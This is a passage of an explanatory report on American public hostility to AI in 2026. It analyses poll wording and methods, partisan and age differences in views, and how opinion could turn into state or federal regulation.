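# Public hostility to AI across party lines, and whether it can change culture or regulation

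## What counts as hostility to AI, and how it is measured

Public hostility to artificial intelligence (AI) is a negative judgment of the technology's effects, the speed of its development or the companies that build it. In the United States, this hostility is common among supporters of both major parties. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

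As of December 2026, Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI. In mid-September, none of the bills in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor. By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), but none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

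Several things could explain this gap between opinion and law. People may dislike AI without caring much about it when they vote. They may care but have no organization to represent them, or the industry may be better at blocking laws than the public is at demanding them. Too little time may also have passed for the law to change. To choose among these explanations, we need to know what the pollsters asked, because a headline about Americans turning against AI can be based on any of five different opinions.

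### Five opinions that headlines merge

The broadest of the five is that AI is bad for society. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% of adults took that view in October 2026, while 42% said AI was good for society. The same people were less negative about AI's effect on them personally, with 50% saying it was good and 49% bad.

Thinking that AI is moving too fast is a separate judgment. Someone who expects great benefits from AI can still think this, because they think schools, employers and regulators need time to adjust. Leaders of some frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, though they do not think their products are worthless.

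Distrust of AI companies is about who controls AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey, found that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively. A person who distrusts the companies does not necessarily trust the government to control them.

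Many people also want more regulation. In June and July 2026, 68% of the adults in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI. This doesn't show which rules they want. Someone who wants to ban certain chatbots for children, for example, may never have thought about licensing frontier models.

Finally, people may oppose a data center near their home. Data centers house the computers that train or run AI models, and they use large amounts of electricity and often water. An objection to one can be about power bills, noise or farmland and have little to do with AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's figures are good evidence that this opinion changes separately from the others, because its researchers interviewed mostly the same people twice, about four months apart. Opposition to new data centers in the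 respondent's area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little went from 65% to 68%. Both of these changes are small enough to be chance.

The same person can favor AI on some questions and oppose it on others. Ruth, an invented respondent, is 52, keeps the books for a farm-supply company in rural Indiana and uses a chatbot most working days. She thinks AI will do the country more good than harm, and its pace does not bother her. She does not trust the companies that make it, mainly because of what she has read about chatbots and teenagers, and she would like a law on that. She also has a sign in her yard opposing a data center proposed two miles away, because she expects her electricity bill to rise. Pollsters could record Ruth's answers accurately and still count her as a supporter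 of AI if they asked only about society, or as an opponent if they asked only about the data center.

Many real people are like Ruth. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that among adults who had used AI many times or almost every day in the previous month, 29% expected its effect on the country to be positive, 29% expected it to be negative, and most of the rest expected equal amounts of both. Yet 63% of these heavy users said the government had done too little, and 60% opposed new data centers in their area, close to the 64% among people who had not used AI at all.

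Hostility to AI, in the strict sense, means negative judgments about its effect on society, the pace of its development and the companies building it. Support for regulation and opposition to a data center are demands that hostile people often make, but people who are friendly to AI make them too. Refusing to use AI is also distinct from hostility. About half of US adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Gottfried and colleagues, yet the public has not grown to like AI over that period.

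### How polls measure opinion, and where they go wrong

A poll questions a small group to estimate what a large one thinks, so how the pollster finds the small group matters a great deal. A probability-based poll selects people at random, and nobody can volunteer. The Pew Research Center, for example, picks addresses at random from a list of all US home addresses and writes to them by post, as its methods chief, Courtney Kennedy, explained in *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*. In an opt-in poll, people sign themselves up, often through an advertisement that offers a reward.

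Opt-in polls are cheaper and attract people who want the reward and do not read the questions. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put four trap questions in an opt-in survey of 11,114 adults. One asked whether the respondent had ever visited the International Space Station, and 10% said yes. Across the four questions, 18% claimed at least one thing that was almost certainly false. Such respondents tend to answer "yes" to any question, which would inflate support for any proposal put as a yes-or-no question, including one to regulate AI.

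Kennedy doesn't recommend throwing out every opt-in poll. For a simple question put to all adults, opt-in and probability polls often agree. Opt-in errors are worst for rare behaviors and for young adults, because bogus respondents often claim to be young. Adults under 30 are among the groups most wary of AI, but an opt-in figure for them alone deserves more suspicion than one for the whole country. Probability polls can also fail, for instance through poor weighting, which is the adjustment of the sample to match the population.

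Random selection has the further advantage that its error can be calculated. The margin of error is the range around a result within which the true figure probably lies:

$$\text{margin of error} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{d \times p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of people interviewed, *p* is the share who gave a particular answer, and *d*, the design effect, accounts for the precision lost to weighting. The factor 1.96 sets the usual 95% confidence level, which means that if pollsters repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true figure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,320 people in the summer, with a design effect of 1.67. For a result near 50%, the formula gives a margin of about 3.5 percentage points either way.

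Smaller groups have larger margins of error. The summer survey included only 157 independents, so by the same formula a figure for them could be off by about 10 points. The party gap, the percentage-point difference between Democrats and Republicans on a question, has a margin of roughly 7.5 points because it combines the errors of two groups. The gap on local data centers was 15 points (69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed them), which is too large to be explained by chance. The gap on whether AI would harm the country was 5 points (41% to 36%), so the two parties may have been equally pessimistic.

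The margin of error covers only random sampling error, and ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) warn that this is not the only reason polls differ. With AI, the wording of the question often matters more. The October poll, in which 57% called AI bad for society, gave people little choice but to answer "good" or "bad". In February, when Gottfried and colleagues asked about the next 20 years, they also offered "equally positive and negative" and "not sure". Together, 44% of adults chose those two answers, and only 40% chose a negative one. The two surveys could differ this much without anyone changing their mind. The positive share was 16%, against 42% in October, so on these figures the middle options drew more from AI's supporters than from its critics.

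The question about pace gives more consistent results. In the Associated Press poll, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". In the Pew survey, which allowed "not sure", 63% said "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". It seems that almost all of the 16% who chose "not sure" would otherwise have said the pace was about right or too slow. YouGov (2026) found a higher share saying "too fast" in May, at 71%, while Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported a lower one, with half of voters saying AI was moving too fast.

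Respondents also interpret "AI" in their own ways. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the newsletter Second Raven asked 500 adults in October 2025 whether AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, then used an AI interviewer to find out what each person had been picturing. Among people who had thought only about effects on individuals, 62% saw more benefits and 10% disagreed. Among those who had considered society, 31% saw more benefits and 39% disagreed. Nobody assigned these frames at random, and people who already worried about AI may have been the ones who thought of society, so Second Raven goes too far in concluding that the frame determined the answer. The result still fits the October poll, in which the same adults rated AI more favorably for themselves than for the country.

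Pollsters can also influence answers through framing. America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, asked people about AI policy, then asked again after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%, an increase the group put at 14%. But in a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters still chose careful development when the alternative was rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

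An advocacy poll, one commissioned by a group that campaigns on the issue, needs a second source because the sponsor chooses the framing, the questions and their order, and which results to publish. The published results can be accurate and still give a lopsided picture. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) makes this complaint about an AI survey by Blue Rose Research, whose last slide disclosed that the aim was to find the rhetoric that most "increases support for Democrats". ITIF is a think tank friendly to the technology industry, so it has its own interest in the issue, but the slide is a fair reason for caution.

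Results from a pollster with a stake in the issue can be checked against a similar question asked by a pollster without one. Navigator Research, which also publishes advice on political messaging, reported in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, including 61% of Republicans. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little and found similar results, with 68% of Americans and 58% of Republicans saying it had.

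### Who has the power to act

Federal, state and local governments each hold some power over AI in the United States. Congress writes federal law, and the president signs or vetoes it and can direct federal agencies by executive order. States have broad authority over consumer protection, insurance, schools and employment, and state commissions regulate most electricity rates. Cities and counties control zoning and building permits, so a county board may be able to block a data center even if it has no authority over how a company trains its models there.

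The Constitution places valid federal law above state law, so Congress can override state laws through preemption. It can set a ceiling, which forbids states to go further, or a floor, which lets them add to a federal minimum. The choice between them has become one of the main disputes in AI policy. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three bills under consideration in December overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. States can also override their own cities and counties, so a local vote against a data center is not always final.

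In some places, voters can bypass their representatives through ballot measures, which are proposals that voters approve or reject at an election. In about half the states, and in many cities and counties, citizens can put a measure on the ballot by collecting enough signatures. There is no national equivalent.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise unlimited sums, including from companies, and spend them on elections, but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. In practice, it buys advertisements for or against a candidate. Industries that fear regulation and groups that want it can both use super PACs.

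### From opinion to action

Hostility to AI can stall at any of five stages before it changes what companies must do: opinion, salience, organized pressure, official action and enforcement.

Salience is how much an issue influences how a person votes or acts. A voter may want a law on chatbots but still choose a senator based on grocery prices, so the senator can ignore that voter's views on AI without losing the vote. Even a voter who puts AI first may not know which party to support. In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 49% said "neither" when asked which party they trusted more to handle AI.

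Organized pressure turns scattered opinions into something an official has to respond to, such as a lawsuit, a crowded zoning hearing, a donation, or a letter from groups with members in every state. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and other organizations in a letter asking the Senate's leaders for binding safety standards set by the government and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Companies also organize, usually with more money, and they may want the opposite.

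Official action covers statutes, executive orders, permits and court rulings. Someone then has to enforce the rule. A law with no inspectors, no budget and trivial fines may barely change a company's conduct, even though its passage looked like a victory for public opinion.

Culture can change without official action. A teacher can go back to handwritten exams, a magazine can refuse AI illustrations, and customers can drop a product because its new AI feature annoys them. A company that expects to lose customers may change its plans before any regulator acts.

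### A short timeline

- November 30, 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduces much of the public to modern AI.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a moratorium, or temporary halt, on state AI laws.
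- June 4, 2026: Roll Call reports the Obernolte–Trahan draft, with its three-year preemption of state laws.
- September 29, 2026: President Donald Trump meets AI executives at the White House and, as ABC News reports, says they have signed a "constitution" to police themselves.
- November 3, 2026: Americans vote in midterm elections that, as Hashim and colleagues note, will return Congress to the Democrats in January.
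- Early December 2026: Two Democrats and a Republican in the House release a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and Senator Adam Schiff proposes the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

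## What polls find among Democrats, independents and Republicans

In 2026, pollsters found that both Democrats and Republicans were wary of AI, Democrats usually more so. The size of the gap depends on the question. The two parties are only a few points apart on whether AI will harm the country, but more than 20 points apart on whether the government has done too little to regulate AI.

The table below compares the main polls of 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents the AP-NORC poll from September, and Fortune gave its results by party, though only as rough fractions. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University's interviewers called random telephone numbers and spoke to people directly. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters, a narrower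 group than all adults. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* covers a Vanderbilt University survey. The spring figures on regulation come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. YouGov's poll is opt-in, so its figures need more caution.

A positive gap means a larger share of Democrats than of Republicans gave the answer. Pew and Annenberg count independents who lean toward a party as supporters of that party, so Annenberg has few independents left and Pew's party figures cover only the two parties.

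| Poll | Dates and sample (2026) | Question, with the answer shown | Dem. % | Ind. % | Rep. % | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, reported by Axios | Feb. 20–23; 1,032 adults | Regulating AI: favor | 56 | – | 61 | −5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19; 1,320 adults | Impact of AI on the US over the next 10 years: negative | 41 | 46 | 36 | 5 |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1; adults | Pace at which AI is advancing: too quickly | 71 | 59 | 66 | 5 |
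| Fox News, reported by Balara | May 15–18; 1,002 registered voters | Priority for regulation, public interests or innovation: public interests | 83 | 82 | 77 | 6 |
| Pew, reported by Gottfried and colleagues | Feb. 17–23; 5,119 adults | Impact of AI on society over the next 20 years: negative | 43 | – | 37 | 6 |
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23; 1,397 adults | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life: more harm | 59 | 58 | 52 | 7 |
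| Pew, reported by Gottfried and colleagues | Feb. 17–23; 5,119 adults | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly: not too much or none | 65 | – | 53 | 12 |
| Pew, reported by Gottfried and colleagues | Feb. 17–23; 5,119 adults | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively: not too much or none | 74 | – | 61 | 13 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, reported by ABC News | October; adults | AI good or bad for society: bad | 63 | 58 | 47 | 16 |
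| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23; 1,397 adults | Effect of AI on the number of job opportunities: a decrease | 78 | 73 | 61 | 17 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19; 1,320 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or the right amount to regulate AI: too little | 80 | 61 | 58 | 22 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb. 17–March 20; 1,330 adults | Same question: too little | 77 | 72 | 53 | 24 |
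| AP-NORC, reported by Fortune | Sept. 24–28; 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development: too fast | about 75 | – | about 50 | about 25 |
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23; 1,397 adults | Is the government doing enough to regulate the use of AI: no | 88 | 80 | 59 | 29 |

### Whether the parties agree

The parties agree on many questions in the table, in the sense that most Democrats and most Republicans give the same answer. Majorities of both say the government has done too little, expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and would put the public's interests ahead of innovation. They differ on the broadest question, whether AI is good or bad for society. In the October poll, 51% of Republicans called it good and 47% called it bad, while clear majorities of Democrats and independents called it bad. Many Republicans seem to want more regulation of a technology they don't consider harmful overall.

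A stricter meaning is that the same share of each party gives the same answer. To test that, we need the margin of error of the gap:

$$\text{margin of the gap} = \sqrt{m_D^2 + m_R^2}$$

Here *m_D* is the margin of error for Democrats and *m_R* is the margin for Republicans. In the February Pew survey these were 2.2 and 2.3 points, so the gap has a margin of about 3.2 points. The 6-point gap on AI's effect on society is small but too large to be chance. Among Gottfried and colleagues' respondents, men and women differed about as much as the parties did, with 43% of women and 36% of men expecting a negative effect. The Vanderbilt survey was much smaller, and the margin for its gap is probably about 8 points, so the Republicans' lead over Democrats there may be chance.

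Three of the four widest gaps come from questions about whether the government has done enough, asked while a Republican was president. A Republican who would like more rules may hesitate to say that President Trump's government has failed to write them, and a Democrat may say so partly out of dislike for Trump. The Vanderbilt and Annenberg polls can be compared because their dates overlapped in late winter. In the Vanderbilt poll, 56% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favored regulating AI. In the Annenberg poll, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. The surveys differ in other respects too, but we would expect this pattern if the Annenberg question also measured approval of the government.

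This explanation doesn't cover the AP-NORC result, because the question was about the pace of AI and did not mention the government. Four months earlier, YouGov asked nearly the same question and found a gap of only 5 points. Democrats answered similarly in both polls (71% in YouGov's and about 75% in AP-NORC's), so almost all of the difference comes from Republicans, at 66% and about 50%. YouGov's use of an opt-in sample may explain this. Republicans may also have responded to a party cue, a signal from a party's leaders that tells supporters what people like them think. By the fall, leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown and Trump was arguing against one, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Republicans may have started to hear a question about pace as a question about Trump. Testing these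 explanations would require the same pollster to ask both parties the same question again.

Combining "very concerned" and "somewhat concerned" answers can also make the parties look more alike than they are. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were very or somewhat concerned about AI, but only 28% of Republicans were very concerned, compared with 49% of Democrats.

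Some news coverage overstated the agreement. Ortutay and Sanders began their Associated Press story with worries that "cross party lines," then described bipartisan concern about the speed of development. They gave the figures by party, three-quarters and about half, much later. Shawn Patterson Jr., an analyst at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, said in its release that "the demand for regulation is not a partisan issue." Majorities in both parties did want regulation in that survey, but the gap between them was 24 points. John Geer, who co-directs the Vanderbilt poll, made a similar remark about anxiety in general, and his figures on AI regulation support the point better than Annenberg's do.

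Coverage can also overstate the partisan divide. The Washington Times (2026), citing the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of companies' reputations, described Democrats as having almost no favorable view of AI companies and Republicans as growing only more positive. Republicans may well view these companies more favorably than before, but Gottfried and colleagues found that 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

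### Where independents stand

Independents are usually closer to Democrats than to Republicans. In the Quinnipiac poll, 80% of independents said the government was not doing enough, compared with 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. In an April Fox News poll, slightly more independents (64%) than Democrats (61%) had an unfavorable view of AI. In YouGov's polling, however, independents were the least likely of the three groups to say that AI was advancing too quickly.

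The results also depend on who counts as an independent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring press release put the share of independents who said "too little" at 72%, but a later table from the same interviews put it at 61%. The first set of tables included 115 independents, and the later one included 162 because the researchers added people who had not answered the question about party. People who won't name a party may also follow politics less closely. Both groups are too small to give a reliable estimate for independents across the country.

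### How concern has changed since 2021

The Pew Research Center has the longest series here that uses a single question. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

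| Year | All adults % | Ages 18–29 % | 30–49 % | 50–64 % | 65 and over % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Almost all of the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that the 2021 question was worded differently, describing AI as computer programs that learn human tasks. The result barely moved when Pew adopted the new wording in 2022, so the wording can't explain the increase. Since 2023 the total has stayed within 2 points.

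Concern has shifted between the parties even though the total has held steady. In 2023, Republicans were more concerned than Democrats, by 59% to 46%. By June 2025, the Republican figure had fallen to 50%, while the Democratic figure, which was 31% in 2021, had risen to 51%. The Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* accurately described that survey, but the two parties had been moving in opposite directions and may have continued to do so. McClain and Park broke down the June 2026 results by age and not by party, so their figures don't show whether Democrats have since pulled ahead.

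Other questions that Pew has repeated do show that a partisan gap has opened, at least on trust. In August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, those figures were 61% and 74%, making Democrats the less confident party by 13 points. Over the same period, a 12-point gap appeared in confidence in AI companies, on which Gottfried and colleagues report no meaningful difference between the parties in 2024.

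The change of president probably explains much of this. A Pew Research Center survey in March 2025, two months after Trump took office, found that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, against 36% of Democrats. Asked about the European Union, 54% of Democrats trusted it to do so, but only a third of Republicans did. Both parties seem to have been judging each government as much as its ability to regulate AI. But the presidency can't fully explain Democrats' concern, which rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while a Democrat was in the White House.

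Annenberg's, the poll series with party figures for two dates in 2026, shows no widening of the gap between the parties. Between late winter and summer, the gap went from 24 points to 22 on whether the government had done too little about AI, and from 7 to 5 on whether AI would harm the country. Chance could easily explain both changes. Annenberg finished its second round of interviews in July, so its figures don't cover the fall, when the argument over a slowdown became more prominent.

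Some pollsters other than Pew have found that opinions of AI are getting worse. Quinnipiac University found that the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Most of that rise coincided with a fall in the share with no opinion, from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good fell by 4 points. Semafor reported a similar increase in polling by Bentley University and Gallup, where the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, after two years of improving attitudes.

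These results are compatible with Pew's flat trend. In 2026, 37% of people told Pew they were "equally concerned and excited," and a person can give that answer every year while becoming more pessimistic about a particular effect of AI. The share of people in Pew's surveys who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs did rise, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

### Which fears the parties share

The next table compares specific fears. Figures marked "high risk" come from the October poll that ABC News reported. Those marked "negative" are the shares of respondents in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys who expected AI to have a bad effect in that area over the next 10 years. Someone who expects a bad effect may still think it will be small, so the two types of figures aren't directly comparable, though the gaps within each type are.

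| Area | Measure | Dem. % | Ind. % | Rep. % | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater economic inequality | High risk | 66 | 57 | 36 | 30 |
| Environment | Negative | 58 | 50 | 37 | 21 |
| Employment and jobs | Negative | 66 | 57 | 50 | 16 |
| Human extinction | High risk | 40 | 34 | 24 | 16 |
| Household utility costs | Negative | 45 | 35 | 31 | 14 |
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | High risk | 68 | 63 | 55 | 13 |
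| Accuracy of news and information | Negative | 57 | 52 | 45 | 12 |
| Privacy and data security | Negative | 74 | 68 | 65 | 9 |
| Children's safety online | Negative | 66 | 56 | 57 | 9 |
| US competition with China | Negative | 47 | 36 | 40 | 7 |
| Mental health | Negative | 52 | 38 | 46 | 6 |

Privacy and children's safety are the clearest shared fears. Large majorities of both parties expect AI to do harm in these areas, and the partisan gaps are among the smallest in the table. In the October poll, 73% of adults, including a majority of each party group, also saw a high risk that AI would break into secure computer systems. A politician who wants support from both parties would do well to start with these subjects.

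Concerns about AI's effects on inequality and the environment are much more common among Democrats. The two parties already disagree about both subjects apart from AI, and they seem to carry that disagreement into their views of it. AP-NORC found a similar split over what the government should prioritize, with more Democrats than Republicans giving high priority to limiting environmental harm, and more Republicans giving it to growing the economy and competing with countries like China.

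Jobs are harder to classify. Majorities of both parties think AI will reduce the number of jobs, and in the AP-NORC poll most people in both wanted the government to protect workers. Democrats are more pessimistic about the overall job market, but it isn't clear that they are more worried about their own jobs. In Annenberg's spring survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours. But in Quinnipiac's March poll, 24% of Democratic workers and 26% of Republican workers were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, and independents were the most worried at 34%. Losing some hours is a milder threat than becoming obsolete, and that difference in wording may matter more to Democrats. Both surveys also had small samples of employed people in each party group.

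Democrats and Republicans agree more about controlling AI than about the risk that it will cause human extinction. Most in both parties told the AP-NORC poll that it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans said AI carried a high risk of human extinction. People can want control for less extreme reasons, such as preventing bad AI decisions about loans or medical care. The wording of the question also matters. YouGov asked about a much stronger claim, adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence. Only 22% of adults agreed, and half disagreed.

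Competition with China is a higher priority for Republicans than for Democrats, but few Republicans expect AI to help. In Annenberg's spring survey, only 4% of Republicans thought AI would have a positive effect on US competition with China, 40% expected a negative one, and nearly 3 in 10 were not sure. The question is ambiguous, so some people may have meant that the United States would fall behind, and others that the rivalry would become more dangerous. The parties split more clearly over whether to work with other countries. In the May Fox News poll, about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently.

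### Which party people trust on AI

Neither party has a secure advantage on AI. When Fox News asked voters in April which party would handle it better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Independents preferred the Democrats by 54% to 46%, and 13% of Republicans also chose the Democrats. About half of adults chose "neither" in the October poll that offered that option, which suggests that many of the April answers reflected party loyalty rather than a view about AI.

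In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. That total must include some Republicans. In Pew's February sample, 45% of adults were Republicans or leaned that way. If AP-NORC's sample had a similar balance, about a quarter of Republicans would have had to disapprove to reach 67%, even if every other adult disapproved. The real share is probably higher, since some of the other adults must have approved.

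Many people also doubt the government's ability to regulate AI, though Republicans are less doubtful. In the poll behind CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, Democrats and independents were skeptical that government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately, while Republicans were divided. Pew found more doubt among Republicans, perhaps because it asked about confidence that the government would regulate AI "effectively."

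The Annenberg Public Policy Center measured how partisan AI is compared with other issues. Its spring survey asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better. That 65-point gap was the narrowest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI also drew the most "about the same" answers, including 22% from each party. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the center, took this as a sign that AI was not very polarized by the standards of American politics. The comparison supports his reading, but 65 points is still a large gap, and most people who chose between Trump and Harris on AI chose their own party's candidate.

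### Age

Young adults now expect more harm from AI than older people do, even though they use chatbots more. In the February Pew survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 35% of those 65 and over. In the October poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over. Views about AI's effect on the environment differ more by age than by party. In Annenberg's summer survey, 67% of adults under 30 and 35% of those 65 and over expected a negative effect, a gap of 32 points, while the gap between the parties was 21 points.

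Young adults were the least concerned age group in Pew's trend until 2024. The share who were concerned then rose by 16 points in two years, to 55%, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 56% to 47%. These changes nearly cancel out, so they don't show up in the total. Worry about jobs is one likely reason for the rise among young adults. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, according to McClain and Park. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% of Generation Z (adults born from 1997 to 2008) expected fewer job opportunities, the highest share of any generation.

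Whether younger or older adults are more negative about AI depends on the question. Adults aged 65 and over are still slightly more likely than those under 30 to tell Pew they are more concerned than excited. In Pew's February survey, between 61% and 65% of every age group thought AI was advancing too quickly, although AP-NORC found more concern about pace among people under 30 than among those 60 or older. In February, 21% of adults aged 65 and over were unsure how AI would affect society, compared with 8% of adults under 30.

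Poll results differ on how support for regulating AI varies with age. In Balara's report, 66% of young voters put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of the oldest, and 69% called regulation urgent, compared with 84%. Yet in Annenberg's summer survey, 74% of adults under 30 said the government had done too little, about the same as the 70% among people 65 and over. In Fox News polling from December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely than the oldest to prefer careful development to a race with China. Young people's pessimism about AI doesn't consistently lead to a demand for rules. Some may distrust the people who would write them, but none of these polls tested that.

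YouGov's results on age point the opposite way from most other polls. Among adults under 45, 45% expected AI to affect them positively and 32% negatively, while older adults were more negative than positive. But YouGov's poll is opt-in, and opt-in polls are least reliable for young adults. YouGov also found that 32% of adults under 30 favored a data center in their community, while Annenberg's random sample found 8% in favor of one in their area. Annenberg offered a neutral answer, which would lower its figure somewhat, but the difference is large enough to be a reason to trust the random samples over YouGov on age.

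### Bad for society, good for me

People in every party view AI more favorably when asked about its effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. In the October poll, 63% of Democrats called AI bad for society and 55% called it bad for themselves. Among independents, the figures were 58% and 49%. Among Republicans, 51% called AI good for society and 57% called it good for themselves. The difference was similar in size across parties, but most Democrats still thought AI was bad for them.

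Part of this difference is not specific to AI, since YouGov has found on many topics that Americans are more optimistic about their own lives than about those of other Americans. For example, in the Quinnipiac poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. Both beliefs could be correct if the losses fall on a minority of workers or on people who have yet to find a first job.

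Personal experience may also explain some of it, because people who use a chatbot to draft letters or look things up can see what they gain, but they learn about job losses and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) mostly from the news. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought they hurt it.

Half of adults called AI good for them when the October question asked about it in the present, but questions about its future effects get more negative answers. Asked about the next 20 years, 31% of Pew's respondents expected a negative effect on themselves and 23% a positive one. In the Quinnipiac poll, which asked whether AI will do more good or harm in people's day-to-day lives, 55% said harm and 34% said good. Someone can find AI useful today and still expect it to leave them worse off later.

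Many adults in both parties nevertheless have favorable opinions of AI. In October, 42% of adults called it good for society. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, with the same share among Democrats and Republicans. Quinnipiac's respondents were almost evenly divided on health care more broadly, with 45% expecting more harm and 43% more good. When YouGov showed people a remark by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, without naming him, 65% agreed that AI will open up new ways of doing things that we can't yet imagine.

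Some groups more often expect AI to affect them positively than negatively. In the February Pew survey, 34% of upper-income adults expected a positive effect on themselves and 24% a negative one. Asian Americans were more positive, at 41% to 20%. Among lower-income adults, 17% expected a positive effect and 32% a negative one. These differences between groups are larger than the 4-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in negative answers, so income is a better guide than party to whether someone expects to gain from AI.

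Some people who are optimistic about AI also want more regulation. In Annenberg's spring survey, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country said the government had done too little to regulate it, although a narrow majority of this small group thought the current amount of regulation was about right.

Strong feelings are much more common among AI's critics. In the October poll, 17% of adults called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. On the personal question, the good and bad totals were almost equal, but 15% chose "extremely bad" and 3% chose "extremely good."

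## How much the issue matters to voters and how firm their views are

After the November 2026 midterms, pollsters gave very different accounts of how much AI had mattered. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which over half of voters said AI data centers were a major factor for them. A week after the election, Brent Buchanan, the founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at a *Newsweek* event that AI had driven the votes of only 1%, the lowest figure for any option in his survey (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

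Both results can be right, because the pollsters asked different questions.

### Rating every issue or choosing one

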